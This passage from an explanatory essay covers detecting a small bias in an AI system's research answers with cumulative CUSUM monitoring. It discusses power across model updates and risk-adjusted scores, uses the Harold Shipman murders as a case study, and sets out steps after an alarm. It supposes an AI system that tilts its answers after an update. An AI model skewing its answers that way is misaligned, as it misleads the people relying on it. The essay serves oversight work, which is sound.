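These figures apply when reviewers score every answer. If they score only a random tenth, the 5-point tilt changes about 310 answers before the sample is complete. An amount of reviewing that looks adequate for detecting a bias may be far too small to limit its effects.

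### Model updates and changing questions

A count of reviewed answers is useful only if they all come from the same version of the system. Suppose a system gives 3,000 fair answers, and then an update introduces a bias of 0.1. After 618 more answers, a test of only the new ones has 80% power to detect the bias, while a test of all 3,618 has about 27% because the earlier answers dilute it.

The team should record the model version with every answer and begin a new test at each known update. If updates come every 200 answers, a test of one version has only 41% power. Pooling answers from several versions restores the power if the versions share the same bias, but the result describes their average bias, so opposite biases would cancel. Starting new tests also increases the chance of a false alarm. With 12 updates a year and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm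 in a year is 46%.

A CUSUM can keep running across updates, including unannounced ones. The team can also check for a change by asking every new version the same set of questions.

A change in the questions can also trigger the alarm, because the evidence may support "yes" more often than before. Surgical charts face the same difficulty when a surgeon starts to take sicker patients. Steiner and Woodall's chart solves it by giving each patient an expected risk. For a question with an expected "yes" rate of *p*, their scores become

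- ln[*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)] for a "yes"
- ln[1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)] for a "no"

where *R* is the factor by which the bias multiplies the odds of "yes". A tilt from 50% to 55% corresponds to an *R* of 1.22. On an even question, a "yes" then adds 0.095 and a "no" subtracts 0.105. On a question with an expected rate of 80%, a "yes" adds only 0.037 and a "no" subtracts 0.164.

Someone must supply those expected rates, and mistakes in them make false alarms more frequent. If the team's reference makes fair answers appear to lean by 0.03, the chart with a threshold of 3.9 will raise a false alarm about every 3,000 answers instead of every 10,000.

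### The Shipman case

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years. Other people checked most of these deaths on paper, one at a time, and none of the checks exposed him. Statisticians later worked out when monitoring his death counts could have exposed him. Murder is very different from a slight bias in research answers, but the case is a rare historical test of cumulative monitoring.

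The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003) describes the checks made before a cremation. The attending doctor completed one form, a second doctor made enquiries and completed another, and a medical referee at the crematorium examined both. Shipman usually visited the second doctor, gave a full and persuasive history of the patient and presented his form. In most cases the second doctor questioned nobody else. Even a careful examination of the body would have revealed nothing suspicious. The Inquiry concluded that the second doctor's check, as doctors practised it, did nothing to deter Shipman or detect his crimes.

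The reviewers also did not notice how many of Harold Shipman's patients were dying. One medical referee authorised the cremation of 176 of them, 107 of whom he had killed, but she processed about 2,000 deaths a year from many doctors. The local registrars each kept a separate register, and no one was responsible for compiling statistics. The Shipman Inquiry found that neither the referee nor any registrar should have noticed the excess from the numbers alone.

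The Shipman Inquiry thought that better individual checks could have worked. If the second doctors had been required to question relatives or carers, Shipman's lies would probably have been discovered at some stage. A review of single cases can succeed when the reviewer has evidence that the person under review did not supply.

#### Two statistical verdicts

Frankel, Sterne and Davey Smith (2000), in *Mortality variations as a measure of general practitioner performance*, doubted that death counts could have exposed Shipman. He had about 3,600 patients, so the national death rate of 1.1% would predict about 40 deaths a year. They calculated that 18 excess deaths a year could pass an annual test that used a 99% confidence interval. About 45 of England's 9,000 practices would exceed the test's upper limit each year by chance.

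Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) reported in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that a CUSUM could in theory have signalled by the end of 1985, 13 years before Shipman's arrest and just before the death of the woman they describe as his 65th victim. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different tests.

An annual test uses only one year's data. Shipman killed about nine patients a year on average. If 40 deaths are expected in a year, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, nine extra deaths are an excess of only 1.4 standard deviations. Over four years, the excess would be 36 deaths and the standard deviation 12.6, so the excess would be 2.9 standard deviations, the same as for 18 extra deaths in a single year. Frankel and colleagues acknowledged that repeatedly high counts could receive extra monitoring, but their calculation did not combine the years. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner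 (2011) state as a general rule that rare adverse events should be monitored cumulatively instead of examined annually.

The two analyses also counted different deaths. Frankel and colleagues compared all deaths on a doctor's list with the national rate. Spiegelhalter and Best discuss retrospective data that compare Shipman with other local doctors, using death certificates he signed for people who died at home or in his practice. Most of his killings fell into this narrower group, which includes fewer natural deaths, so the excess is easier to detect. Frankel and colleagues doubted that restricting the count this way would be enough for an annual test.

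Monitoring every doctor in the country with a chart is harder than showing that one would have caught a known murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 of the 1,009 doctors in a pilot study crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the pilot's alarm rate, monitoring all 27,000 doctors in England and Wales would produce about 320 alarms. The necessary data also did not exist in 1985. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend such charts only as a screening tool, with a cautious investigation in several stages after each signal.

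A team that reviews AI answers can record every answer as it arrives, which makes its task easier in one respect. But it seldom has a baseline as good as the death rate among neighbouring doctors' patients.

### Responding to an alarm

In March 1998, Linda Reynolds, a doctor at the practice across the road from Shipman's, told the coroner that Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months. Her own practice had about three times as many patients and only 14 deaths in that time. According to the Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003), the detective on the case did not understand why the comparison mattered. He arranged for a health authority doctor to read the records of 14 of Shipman's dead patients and look for certain common features.

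Of the 14 patients, 13 were women and 12 had died at home, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in 10 cases. But not every feature appeared in every record, so the doctor reviewing the records concluded there was no pattern. Nobody had told him about the death rates. The police closed the investigation in April, and Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest.

After an alarm about a total, it is better to check whether the total is right, and then look for what explains it, than to reread single cases. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, advise hospitals to stop the chart and check the accuracy of the data before anything else. For AI answers, that means looking for duplicates, reversed scores, missing batches and changes to the review form. Their own chart tracked newborn babies in poor condition, and its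 low threshold gave one false alarm per 1,730 births on average in one of the two groups, so chance is a plausible explanation for any single signal.

The next thing to check is the reference. The mix of questions may have changed, or a stricter reviewer may have joined the team. Rescoring some answers of known lean will show whether the reviewers' zero point has moved.

Real alarms often pass these checks. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined what happened after 154 alarms about death rates in English hospitals. The hospitals attributed 14% to recording errors alone and 2% to an unusual mix of patients. In 69%, they found care that could be improved. This figure may overstate how well the alarms identified problems, because the study had no comparison group, and a close look at hospitals without an alarm would also find something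 to improve. The hospitals thought that poor care might have affected patients' outcomes in 25% of cases.

If the data and reference prove sound, the team should have an independent source answer a random sample of the questions again without seeing the original answers. The source could be human researchers, or a model from another developer if there is reason to think it doesn't share the bias. The sample should come from questions answered after the alarm or from those whose answers the chart did not use, because scores that trigger an alarm tend to exaggerate the bias. In the worked run, the scores after the update averaged 0.13, although the true bias was 0.1.

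The size of this sample depends on how closely the two sets of answers agree. If their lean scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the differences between them vary as much as the scores themselves, and a test for a bias of 0.1 needs 618 questions. A correlation of 0.8 reduces that to about 250.

While this goes on, the team should stop relying on new answers. In the hospital system, the median time from an alarm to the letter notifying the hospital was 15 weeks. At 100 answers a day, a 5-point tilt would change another 525 answers in that time, compared with about 30 before the alarm.

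Once the team has confirmed the bias, it should treat the whole batch as suspect, since rereading cannot single out the affected answers. The chart's last zero gives a rough date for when the bias began. In the worked run, the last zero came after answer 400, so at least the next 500 answers are in doubt. A known update near that point would make the date more credible. The team can then list the decisions that relied on those answers and seek new evidence for the most important ones first. It should restart the chart from zero only after fixing the cause or replacing the system.
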